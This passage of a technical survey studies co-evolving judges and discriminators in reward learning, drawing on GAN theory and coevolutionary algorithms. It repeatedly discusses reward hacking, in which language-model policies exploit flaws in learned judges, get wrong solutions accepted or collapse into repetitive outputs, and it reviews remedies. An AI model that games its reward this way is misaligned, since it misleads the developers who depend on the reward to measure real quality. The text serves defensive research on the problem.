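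Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 2017, in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*, that a discriminator of limited capacity can overlook a severe lack of variety. Consider all discriminators D with p adjustable parameters, whose scores are bounded and change smoothly as the parameters change. In a simple version of the result, the distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference in average score that any of these discriminators can produce:

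$$d(\mu,\nu) = \max_{D}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[D]\big|.$$

Draw m outputs at random from the reference distribution μ, and let $\hat\mu$ be a generator that produces those m outputs equally often and nothing else. If

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{C\,p\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then $d(\mu,\hat\mu) \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$. The constant C depends on the range and smoothness of the scores. In plain words, a generator that has memorised enough examples can satisfy every discriminator of that size, even if the reference distribution contains vastly more. Training the discriminator for longer or on more data does not help, because the result covers every setting of its parameters.

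The proof uses a counting argument. For one fixed discriminator, the average score over m random outputs is close to the true average, and the chance of an error larger than ε shrinks roughly like $e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$. There are about $(p/\varepsilon)^p$ noticeably different discriminators with p parameters. $m\varepsilon^2$ has to exceed roughly $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$ for the averages to be close for all of them at once.

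The theorem proves that such a generator exists, so a small gap does not prove that two distributions match. The theorem does not prove that training will find such a generator. The memorised outputs are also real samples from the reference distribution, so the generator has less variety but not lower quality. For modern judges, the guarantee also requires a very large number of outputs. With 7 billion parameters, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, m is about 17 trillion, while Ye and colleagues had about 192,000 teacher responses. The guarantee therefore does not cover a policy that has collapsed to a handful of answers, and a large discriminator might well detect the collapse.

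Later in 2017, Arora and Yi Zhang tested whether trained image generators really lack variety, in *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* Their test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a sample of s images contains a duplicate with probability of about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N},$$

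which reaches 50% when s is about $1.18\sqrt{N}$. Arora and Zhang drew samples of generated images, had a program pick out the most similar pairs, and looked at those pairs to see whether they were near-duplicates. With one common type of generator trained on photographs of celebrities, samples of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests a total on the order of 400², or 160,000, different faces, somewhat fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training set. Variety also grew with the size of the discriminator, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

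Developers could run a similar test on a language model by drawing many responses to one prompt and counting near-duplicates. A few very common responses would produce duplicates early even if the rest were varied, so the estimate of N can be too low. The test also doesn't measure the quality of the responses.

### Measurements that separate the cases

Three kinds of measurement can help to tell what lies behind a flat reward curve. The table gives the result to expect from each:

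| Behind the flat curve | Known answers | Held-out judge | Current policy scored by old judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge both improved | Accuracy rises | Score rises | Score usually rises |
| Neither changed much | No change | No change | No change |
| Policy found a hack that the current judge accepts | Accuracy falls if the hack affects answers | Score falls unless this judge accepts the hack too | Score may rise or fall |

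Testing against known answers comes closest to measuring objective fitness. Cartlidge describes how Hillis ran the best sorting network of each generation on every possible input and plotted the share it sorted correctly. This is feasible for 16 numbers because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers. Few tasks allow such a complete check, so most researchers use a fixed sample of tests.

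Cartlidge warns that a fixed sample can fail in two ways. If the tests are too easy or too hard, good and bad players get the same score. If the tests are biased, a player can do well by exploiting the bias, like a tennis player who has only faced right-handed opponents. Mathematics benchmarks have both flaws, because strong models get nearly everything right and a policy can learn patterns specific to one kind of problem. Small samples are also noisy. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 58%, the standard error is about two percentage points, enough to hide a slow decline for some time. A test of final answers also cannot detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

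**A held-out judge**, one that never supplied the policy's reward, can evaluate the policy on tasks without known answers. GPT-4 was the held-out judge in the long Mutual-Taught run, and its scores showed the late decline. Developers should not use this judge to choose which version of the policy to keep, either, because picking the highest-scoring version favours whatever the judge overrates, and its score for that version will tend to be too high.

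Even a properly held-out judge gives only a rough measure of how much a policy has improved. Ma and colleagues graded the same responses with three language models that had not been used in training. For the Qwen policy trained with the standard discriminator, the two graders from the Qwen family gave average gains over the untrained model of 0.6 and 1.1 points, while the third gave 2.7. Because the Qwen graders gave the smaller gains, bias toward their own family does not explain the improvement. But judges from different families can still make the same mistakes, and a policy that exploits such a mistake will get high scores from all of them.

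**Matches with old judges** adapt Cliff and Miller's method. Developers save the judge and the policy at regular intervals, then score every saved policy with every saved judge. The ordinary reward curve uses only pairs saved at the same step. The other pairs allow fairer comparisons because one judge scores many policies on the same scale.

These matches are harder to interpret than matches between robots. A robot that catches an old opponent has really caught it, but an old judge is a frozen reward, and a later policy may score well by exploiting its flaws. The frozen discriminator of Ye and colleagues, for instance, rewarded overlong answers. A higher score from an old judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement. A lower score can be more useful because it shows that the policy has lost something the old judge rewarded. Developers can then read the responses to find out whether it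 was a real strength or an old hack.

To test for masking, developers can give the new judge wrong responses that an earlier judge rejected, then compare how often each judge ranks a good response above a bad one. Average scores would be misleading, since the constant c may differ between the two judges.

All the saved judges come from a single run, so these matches can establish at most historical progress. Judges from independent runs would give some idea of global progress, as the robots from independent runs did. A stricter test is to freeze the policy and train a new attacker to find its faults.

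## Whether repaired exploits stay repaired

Once a policy stops using an exploit, examples of it disappear from the judge's new training data. Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with three kinds of response: a correct answer, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. If the policy stops hallucinating and starts refusing, a discriminator that trains only on the latest responses will learn to penalise refusals, but it no longer trains to give hallucinations low scores. Because its weights keep changing, its score for hallucinations may rise until hallucinating is rewarded again.

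Some faults could return even with an ideal discriminator, which scores a response by the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability of writing it and the policy's. If the teacher hallucinates in 1% of its answers and the policy now does so in 0.1%, a hallucination scores log 10, or about 2.3, higher than a response that both write equally often. Training would then push the policy's hallucination rate back up towards the teacher's.

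If a repaired fault becomes common again, it also reappears in the judge's training data, so the judge can learn to penalise it again. Cycling, in which the policy moves from one fault to another and back, is therefore a greater danger than permanent relapse. If the policy cycles, the quality of the final model depends partly on when training stops.

### A run of wins that returns to its start

Cycling is possible whenever a game is *intransitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack built a minimal example in 2001, in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, to study how a population "chases its own tail". In their intransitive numbers game, each player is a pair of numbers, and larger numbers are better. When two players meet, only the coordinate in which they are closer counts, and the player with the larger number there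 wins. Take a = (1, 6), b = (4, 5) and c = (2, 4):

| Match | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Deciding comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 | 1 | Second: 6 > 5 | a |
| b against c | 2 | 1 | Second: 5 > 4 | b |
| c against a | 1 | 2 | First: 2 > 1 | c |

A search that replaces its current player with any player that beats it can go from c to b to a and back to c, even though each new player beat the last. The sum of the two numbers goes from 6 to 9, then 7, then 6, so two of the three replacements made the player worse by that measure.

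A search won't necessarily get stuck in such a loop. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analysed the simplest possible search, which makes a small random change to one player and keeps the change if the new player beats the old one. Each change it keeps is a random draw from the winning changes, so after n of them the player has moved by about n times the average winning change, with a random scatter that grows only as √n. If changes are equally likely to land anywhere in a disc of radius 1, the average winning change in the numbers game is about +0.12 in each coordinate. The search therefore makes steady progress, and any given early player eventually loses to nearly all later ones.

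Funes and Pujals proved that the search wanders at random only if the winning changes cancel out exactly on average. In the balanced games they studied, holding a tournament among many changed players did not help, and neither did accepting only newcomers that beat several recent ancestors. They also describe a "deceiving" game in which the average winning change leads to players that lose to their own ancestors. A large enough tournament does help in that game.

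*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives conditions under which cycles should fade. If a game is smooth and the players are similar, x's advantage over y is close to the difference between their ratings, r(x) − r(y), and advantages of that form cannot make a cycle. As the spread κ of the players shrinks, the part of their squared advantages that ratings explain shrinks like κ², while the cyclic part shrinks at least as fast as κ⁴. This result does not apply to the numbers game, which is not smooth because its rule jumps from one coordinate to the other.

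The result also fails near an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, where no small change brings a first-order advantage. Both parts can then shrink like κ⁴, so cycles can survive. A discriminator loop is meant to end at this kind of equilibrium. If policies and judges behave similarly, cycling should matter most late in training, when the policy has little left to gain from obvious improvements.

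In actual coevolution runs, populations do lose skills and later regain them. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed for a cube, each training only against the other side's current champion. They then matched the two sides' champions from about every tenth generation against each other. In one run, of the champions sampled from one side, only those from around generations 310 and 460 could beat certain opponents from around generations 410 to 430. The ability to beat those opponents had apparently vanished for about 150 generations and then returned.

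### Rotation in gradient training

Language-model training adjusts parameters by small gradient steps instead of picking winners, but it can go in circles too. Let x be how much longer the policy's answers are than the teacher's, and let y be the judge's penalty for each unit of extra length. The total penalty is

$$V(x,y) = xy.$$

The policy's updates lower V and the judge's updates raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both sides take a gradient step of size h at the same time,

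$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+h^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With h = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and ends each circuit about 37% farther away.

Suppose the answers start out too long and the judge has no penalty for length. It introduces one and raises it for as long as the answers remain too long, so the penalty is highest when they reach the right length. The answers therefore keep getting shorter until they are too short. The judge then lowers the penalty and eventually turns it into a bonus for length, and the answers become too long again. The cause is a penalty that lasts too long, unlike in the hallucination example, where the judge stopped penalising a fault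 too early.

In most reward loops, the policy and the judge take turns updating. If the policy moves first and the judge responds to its new position, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - hxy$ stays constant. For h below 2, the pair therefore stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium, neither converging to it nor diverging from it.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a family of games that includes this one. All the reference data are 0, the generator produces a single number, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope. Near equilibrium, each simultaneous update multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$, where h is the step size and the function f comes from the training loss. The value of f′(0) is 1 for V = xy and ½ for the original adversarial loss. A smaller step slows the growth but never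 stops it, and giving the discriminator several updates per generator update does not make training converge either.

They also worked out which methods converge if training starts near equilibrium with a small enough step. The answer depends on whether the reference data fill the space of possible outputs or lie on a thin surface within it, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels:

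| Training method | Data fill the space | Data may lie on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | Converges | May not converge |
| Wasserstein training, which limits how steep the discriminator can be | May not converge | May not converge |
| Random noise added to real and generated samples | Converges | Converges |
| Penalty on any slope in the discriminator | Converges | Converges |

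The Wasserstein result assumes a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. The Wasserstein method would also converge if the discriminator could train to completion before each generator update.

The slope penalty damps the rotation. In the length example, it subtracts $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from the judge's objective, so the judge's simultaneous update becomes $y_{t+1} = y_t + h(x_t - \gamma y_t)$. For γ below 2, the distance now changes in the long run by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\gamma h+h^2}$ per step, which is less than 1 whenever h is smaller than γ. With h = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the pair spirals inwards by about 2% per step.

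Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point can have the same effect. Suppose its objective includes a penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2$, where $x_0$ is its starting length, as a simple stand-in for the KL penalty. With small steps, the policy and judge settle at x = 0 and y = βx₀. The answers stay at the right length because the judge keeps a constant penalty that balances the pull back towards x₀, so the repair is permanent in this toy case.

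It is unclear how far the toy game's result carries over to language models. Generative Adversarial Distillation, the discriminator method of Ye and colleagues, updates its policy with GRPO, a different rule from the gradient step used by the game's generator. Its models also have billions of parameters, while the game has two. The game does show that a judge can respond correctly to every current fault and still cause old ones to return.

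### The hall of fame

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the *hall of fame* in 1997, and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe how it works:

1. After each generation, copy the best member of each population into an archive.
2. Score new individuals against current opponents and against members of the archive.
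3. Choose the parents of the next generation by these scores.

When individuals are also tested against an archive of past opponents, one that beats only the latest opponents scores poorly. In a reward loop, the archive could hold the policy's old outputs, so the judge has to keep scoring them correctly. It could also hold old judges whose scores count towards the policy's reward, but each old judge may have flaws that the policy can exploit.

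The archive grows with every generation, so testing everyone against all of it soon takes a lot of computation. Testing against a random sample takes less, but protects less well against the return of old weaknesses. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* tested a version of this on predator and prey robots, in which each evaluation used ten opponents from an archive that gained one member per generation. After 1,000 generations, any one old opponent had only about a 1% chance of being in the sample. If only that opponent exposed a certain weakness, the weakness would usually go unpenalized.

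The robots' results suggest that variety matters at least as much as memory. Each run had ten phases, and with the plain archive, the final robots did steadily better against older opponents only as far back as the last four. The best predators from all four methods also faced the best prey from all four, scored on a scale where 1 would mean an instant catch. Predators from the plain archive averaged 0.28, while those from a shared archive, which was more varied because ten separate populations had filled it, averaged 0.42.

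The best predators, at 0.57, came from a method with no archive. It kept 80 robots on each side and trained copies of some of them against ten opponents at a time. Every 20 generations it tested the copies against all 80 opponents, most of which they had not just trained against, and replaced robots with copies that outperformed them. The methods ranked in the same order for prey. For reward learning, this suggests checking a policy update against faults outside the current training batch before keeping it, though the robots' tests had the advantage of an exact score.

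*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) proves that variety alone is not enough in a particular turn-based game. The game has n challenges, each with two possible forms. A match shows at most one form of each challenge, so a player can win without knowing how to answer the other. An evolutionary algorithm that tests players only against random opponents almost certainly needs a number of matches that grows exponentially with n, while a coevolutionary algorithm that preserves variety almost certainly needs at most roughly $n^2\log^3 n$. Random opponents cover many situations but too rarely play well enough to reach the difficult ones. A judge trained mainly on a policy's early outputs might have a similar problem, since its training data would include many kinds of fault but few subtle ones.

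### Pareto archives

Keeping the best performers of each generation does not guarantee that skills survive, and neither does keeping only the hardest tests. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) gives a small example. A learner passes test A but fails test B. The archive drops A because B appears to be the stronger test. The next learner passes B but fails A. It replaces the first learner because it does better on the one remaining test, and the archive no longer contains a learner that passes A.

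De Jong's archive avoids this by never dropping a test. One learner *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate new learners and new tests.
2. Add the new tests that are needed to reveal something valuable about a new learner.
3. Add each new learner unless an archived learner dominates it or has exactly the same results.
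4. Remove any learner that another one dominates, but keep every test.

This guarantees *monotonic progress*. If a single learner in the archive can pass a set of archived tests, some single learner there will be able to pass that whole set at every later time. Each recorded advance also adds a set that no earlier learner could pass. The guarantee holds because a learner leaves the archive only when another does at least as well on every test, and the archive keeps all the old tests to check this.

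De Jong tried the archive on a problem where random changes made learners worse more often than better. Over 50 runs of 10,000 generations, learners in the archive improved reliably, while the same search without the archive got worse.

But the number of archived tests kept growing, and de Jong showed that no fixed number of layers of near-best learners and tests can replace the full collection. A pruned collection can still work well in practice, but it loses the guarantee.

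The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast progress will be, because an archive can only keep improvements that the search finds. Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, note that reaching a desired quality may take infeasibly long. The same is true of related archives that guarantee progress towards the highest average score or towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

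Choosing tests well can make the search more efficient. Yo and de Jong used a problem with only 512 possible tests, so they could measure every solution's true quality. They compared four ways of scoring evolving tests. The best method gave tests credit both for being difficult and for separating solutions that few other tests could separate. For the same total number of trials, all four methods, using 64 tests at a time, produced better solutions than a search that used all 512. Similarly, it might be better to fill a judge's archive with rare, informative faults than with a random sample of old outputs.

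For reward hacking, the Pareto guarantee is close to what a developer would want, since a repaired exploit would stay repaired. But the guarantee applies to the archive as a whole, so the policy in training could still return to an old exploit, and the developer would have to go back to a stored copy. Different stored policies might also resist different exploits, with none resisting them all. The proof also takes the test results as given, so if a learned judge marked a good response as a fault, the archive would preserve that mistake just as it would a real discovery.

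### Replaying the policy's earlier responses

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested a limited form of memory in a reward loop for language models. They trained student models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using Generative Adversarial Distillation, but drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of earlier student responses, which they call *persistent negatives*. Each old response stayed paired with its prompt and the teacher's answer. The old pairs replaced fresh ones, so the discriminator trained on no more data than before. The policy still learned only from its own fresh responses.

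If h is the distribution of the pooled responses and ρ their share of the batch, the ideal discriminator's score becomes

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{(1-\rho)\,\pi(y)+\rho\,h(y)} + c.$$

In the earlier example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the two score the same once the policy matches the teacher. Suppose half the batch still comes from the old policy, which gave A 20% of the time and B 80%. The denominator is then 0.5 for both answers, and A scores log 4, or about 1.39, above B, so the discriminator still penalises favouring B after the policy has stopped doing it.

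Because of this memory, the reward continues to push the policy towards A even though the policy already gives B as often as the teacher does. In the game V = xy, old responses would likewise keep the penalty growing after the extra length was gone, which would widen the rotation. Replaying old outputs helps when a judge loses its penalties too soon, but can make things worse when the penalties last too long.

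The pool can also make the reward fluctuate less. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the current policy produces A only 20% of the time, but recent versions produced it half the time. The pool reduces the score difference between A and B from 2.77 to 2.01, so one unusual batch has less influence.

Three language-model graders scored students trained with the pool 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than students trained without it, averaged over four sets of prompts. The scale runs to 100, and 50 means parity with a reference answer. Students trained with the pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, grader and prompt set, but these results are not independent because the same prompts and references recur. The experiment used three random seeds for each student.

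The discriminator was also steadier. In checks before each update, the share of teacher responses that it scored above the student's fresh ones varied less and dipped below 50% less often:

| | Without the pool | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest value | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Checks below 50% | 6 | 1 |

Each method was run only once, so the fall from six dips to one could easily be partly luck. Each discriminator was also paired with a different student, so the students may explain the change as much as the discriminators do.

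The experiment is evidence that the pool makes the judge steadier and the answers somewhat better. Ma and colleagues did not track any particular fault over time, so the experiment does not show that old hacks return without the pool or that the pool prevents their return. A dip below 50% need not come from an exploit, and if it does, the exploit may be new.

The pool probably doesn't protect against slow cycles, because it held only 4,096 comparisons, enough for about 16 updates, or 2% of the run. If a fault disappeared for longer than that, the comparisons showing it would have left the pool before it returned. The benefit may therefore come mostly from averaging over recent batches, which reduces noise in the reward whether or not the policy cycles.

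Wolf and colleagues trained their best judges on every round's preferences. This gave the judges a longer memory but also more data, so their success does not settle the question. A direct test would record specific faults as the policy drops them, then measure, hundreds of updates later, how the current judge scores saved examples of those faults and how often the policy writes new examples. Running this with no pool, a short pool and a pool covering the whole run would separate the value of remembering old faults from the value of a smoother reward.

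## Whether the judge and the policy keep pace

A judge that can detect every old fault can still give all the policy's outputs the same score, which leaves the policy no gradient to learn from. This happens when the judge is so far ahead of the policy that every output scores low, or so far behind that every output passes, including the hacks.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and the judge gives each a 1 or a 0. The last column gives the GRPO advantages, which measure each score against the group's average:

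| Judge | Correct answer | Near miss | Hack | Nonsense | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Far behind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Fooled by the hack | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |

When the scores are equal, every difference from the average is zero, so a judge that accepts everything doesn't push the policy towards the hack or away from it. The hack spreads when the judge accepts it but still rejects other responses, as in the last row.

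Ties become common when nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. If each response passes independently with probability p, a group of G responses contains both passes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of four, this is 87.5% when half of all responses pass, but only 3.9% when 1% or 99% do.

Judges that give graded scores rarely produce exact ties, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even tiny differences between scores can produce large advantages. For example, scores of 0.009, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. This helps if the tiny differences reflect quality, but if they are noise, GRPO amplifies them just as much.

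### When a discriminator becomes too good

The best-known theory of this problem comes from generative adversarial networks, where the generator learns differently from a policy. Training calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the discriminator's output, then uses the result to adjust the generator. The generator's learning therefore depends on the slope of the discriminator's output as well as its value.

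In the original design, the discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real, and its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

The generator tries to lower the second term. One might expect a better discriminator to give better guidance, but in practice the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why:

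1. Real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. Generated images do too, if the generator builds them from fewer random numbers than there are pixels.
2. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two curves drawn on paper usually meet only at isolated points.
3. A discriminator can therefore output 1 for practically every real image and 0 for practically every generated one, and stay constant in a small region around each.
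4. A constant output has no slope, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

Real discriminators are only close to perfect. If ε bounds how far the discriminator is from a perfect one, in both value and slope, the size of the generator's gradient is less than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where M measures how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its parameters. Cutting the discriminator's error from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 0.11M to 0.01M.

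To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator with the most training, whose images were already very good. Over 4,000 discriminator updates, the gradient available to the generator fell by up to five orders of magnitude.

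Developers often have the generator minimise −log D instead, which gives it a large gradient when the discriminator confidently classifies its images as fake. But Arjovsky and Bottou proved that these updates have infinite variance and no preferred direction if a nearly perfect discriminator's remaining errors are random noise. In their experiments, the updates made the images noticeably worse. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding random noise to both real and generated images. The noise thickens the surfaces on which the two sets of images lie until they overlap, and the gradient then moves generated images towards nearby real ones.

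The argument only partly applies to language models. GRPO uses the discriminator's scores but not their slope, so a constant score around one response does no harm if other responses score differently. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, the policy improved even though the discriminator usually scored the teacher's responses higher, presumably because the discriminator still ranked the policy's own responses usefully. The danger is greater early in training, when all the policy's responses may look equally unlike the teacher's. The imitation warm-up in Generative Adversarial Distillation should reduce this danger.

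### Disengagement in coevolution

Researchers on coevolutionary algorithms call the same failure *disengagement*. Cartlidge and Seth Bullock studied it in a game between two populations of 25 individuals, "hosts" that stand for solutions and "parasites" that stand for the tests they face. Each individual is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the string with more ones wins. To give the parasites an advantage, Cartlidge and Bullock made 75% or 90% of the parasites' mutations produce a one, against 50% for the hosts.

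With the 90% bias, every parasite was beating every host within 50 generations. Selection could then no longer favor the better hosts, and random mutation returned the population to about 50 ones. Hosts that faced randomly generated opponents did better, with around 60 ones, because a few of those opponents happened to be at the right level of difficulty. Hosts that stayed engaged with their parasites reached about 90.

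Ordinary selection makes disengagement more likely. When most parasites win every match, only the few that lose to some hosts can separate better hosts from worse ones. These parasites also have the lowest scores, so they leave few offspring and disappear from the population.

A language-model policy has no random mutations, so it won't drift in the same way when all its advantages are zero. But a KL penalty would still pull it back towards the reference model.

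### Rewarding opponents for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, *reduced virulence*, takes its name from parasites that spread better if they don't kill their hosts too quickly. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score. Its fitness is

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which is highest at x = λ. With λ = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. With λ = 0.75, the fittest parasites win three-quarters as often as the best one. With λ = 0.5 they win half as often, and the parasite with the most wins gets a fitness of zero.

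In the example runs, setting λ to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged under both mutation biases. But in 30 runs that began with the populations far apart and already disengaged, the value of λ made no difference to how long they took to re-engage. If all parasites win equally often, the formula gives them all the same fitness, whatever λ is.

Weaker opponents can also reduce performance. When Cartlidge set up the game so that players could not disengage, average performance after 600 generations was 99.1% of the maximum with λ = 1, 94.8% with λ = 0.75, and 75.1% with λ = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that keeps the two sides engaged.

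Sorting networks gave a more realistic test. Networks of 45 comparisons had to sort 13 numbers, and each parasite was a set of 40 lists to sort. Reduced virulence produced clearly better networks than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. When any network could meet any parasite, ordinary coevolution with populations smaller than 100 produced networks no better than those evolved against random lists. Making tests too hard can apparently cancel the whole benefit of adapting them.

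Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, describe an earlier attempt to reward tests directly for being informative. It rewarded individuals for producing widely varying scores among their opponents, and it failed because such individuals were usually not much of a challenge.

Later methods adjust the balance automatically. One raises or lowers λ each generation to bring the parasites' average score close to a target. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed a simpler method, *substitution of the fittest*, which replaces individuals instead. Let δ be the difference between the two populations' average scores, and n the size of each population. Whenever δ grows, the method calculates

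$$\kappa = n\,\delta^{1/\delta}$$

and rounds up. In the population that is behind, the κ fittest individuals replace the κ weakest. In the population that is ahead, the κ weakest replace the κ fittest. With 25 individuals and δ = 0.5, κ is 7.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared the two methods across 50 combinations of mutation bias, with 50 runs for each. Substitution kept the populations engaged in every run for 38 combinations, while the automatic λ did so for 12. But the two methods found the best possible hosts about equally often, and when one side had a very large advantage, the automatic λ got closer to the optimum. Progress requires keeping both sides engaged, but better engagement does not guarantee more progress. Substitution also can't help fully separated populations, because at δ = 1, κ equals n and nothing changes.

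These methods are safer for tests than for learned judges. An easier list is still a fair test of a sorting network, but a deliberately lenient judge would have to accept some outputs that it could identify as bad, which is the mistake that reward hacking exploits. In reward learning, it would be safer to apply the idea to the choice of prompts, by picking ones that the policy answers correctly about half the time, without lowering the judge's standards.

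### A discriminator that waits for the policy

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) built a waiting rule into a co-evolving reward in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. They trained a small model to play chords along with a live melody without seeing upcoming notes. Several frozen models rewarded chords that fitted the melody, and fixed rules penalised faults such as long silences. The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fitted almost anything. One musician complained that an earlier system with this problem "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

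To discourage this, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in a collection of songs. If D is the probability it assigns to a sequence being real, the policy earns an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1 - D).$$

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the policy's. After that, it stays frozen until the average of this extra reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0. A single sequence earns 1.0 when D is about 0.63, so the discriminator resumes learning only after the policy has become fairly good at fooling it. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator received 67 updates. Of these, 40 came in the first 200 policy updates, so it averaged about one for every 30 of the policy's after that.

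The results below are for melodies held out from training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety is an estimate of how many distinct patterns the chord sequences contain.

| | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 49.7% | 26.6 |
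| Original songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The gain in variety held across three random seeds and on songs that none of the models had trained on. It also appeared when Wu and colleagues switched to a form of GRPO, where the discriminator raised variety from 16.9 to 26.6.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and found that it adapted faster and gave them more control than the earlier one. That comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, since the earlier system had trained on less varied data and had no bonus for unpredictable choices.

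Wu and colleagues also did not test the waiting rule by itself. They compared training with and without a discriminator, but did not compare a discriminator that waits with one that keeps learning, so it is unclear whether the rule is essential or the discriminator would have worked just as well without it.

In one run, Wu and colleagues kept the discriminator but removed the fixed rules, and hacking returned. The policy produced sequences that broke the basic format for writing chords. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed this. The discriminator may have failed to prevent such an obvious fault because its reward can't fall below zero, so it can withhold a bonus from a bad sequence but can't penalize it. If the other reward models score the sequence highly enough, its total reward can still be high without the bonus. The waiting rule would then keep the discriminator frozen,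 because the average reward it gives would stay low.

Making the discriminator's reward count double did not improve matters in the full system. Harmony fell to 45.6%, and variety slipped slightly.

### Stronger judges

A judge could also keep ahead of hacks by being more capable from the start. The evidence comes mainly from *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, in which Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Another copy of the same model judged whether each solution was correct, without seeing a reference answer.

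Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the policy eventually found ways to get wrong solutions accepted, and its reward rose without a matching rise in its true performance. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as it did with an exact checker.

Simonds and colleagues then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to judge a different 7-billion-parameter policy on calculus problems. The policy's score on a university integration contest rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. They report that GPT-4o resisted manipulation and was much less sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

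None of these judges changed during training, including the small one, which started as a copy of the policy. The experiments therefore show how reliable different frozen judges remain as the policy learns, but they don't directly test updating the judge. They also don't isolate the effect of judge size, because the policy and the task also differed between experiments. On integration problems, the policy improved steadily even with the small judge, which wrongly accepted or rejected roughly 10% of solutions. Part of GPT-4o's apparent resistance may therefore come from the task.

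The GPT-4o run does show that a capable judge need not cause loss of gradient. GPT-4o judged whether solutions were correct, and the policy solved about half the contest problems before training, so both verdicts would have been common. A discriminator, by contrast, may end up rejecting all the policy's outputs as it improves. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether policies will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting it.

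### How long a hack keeps paying

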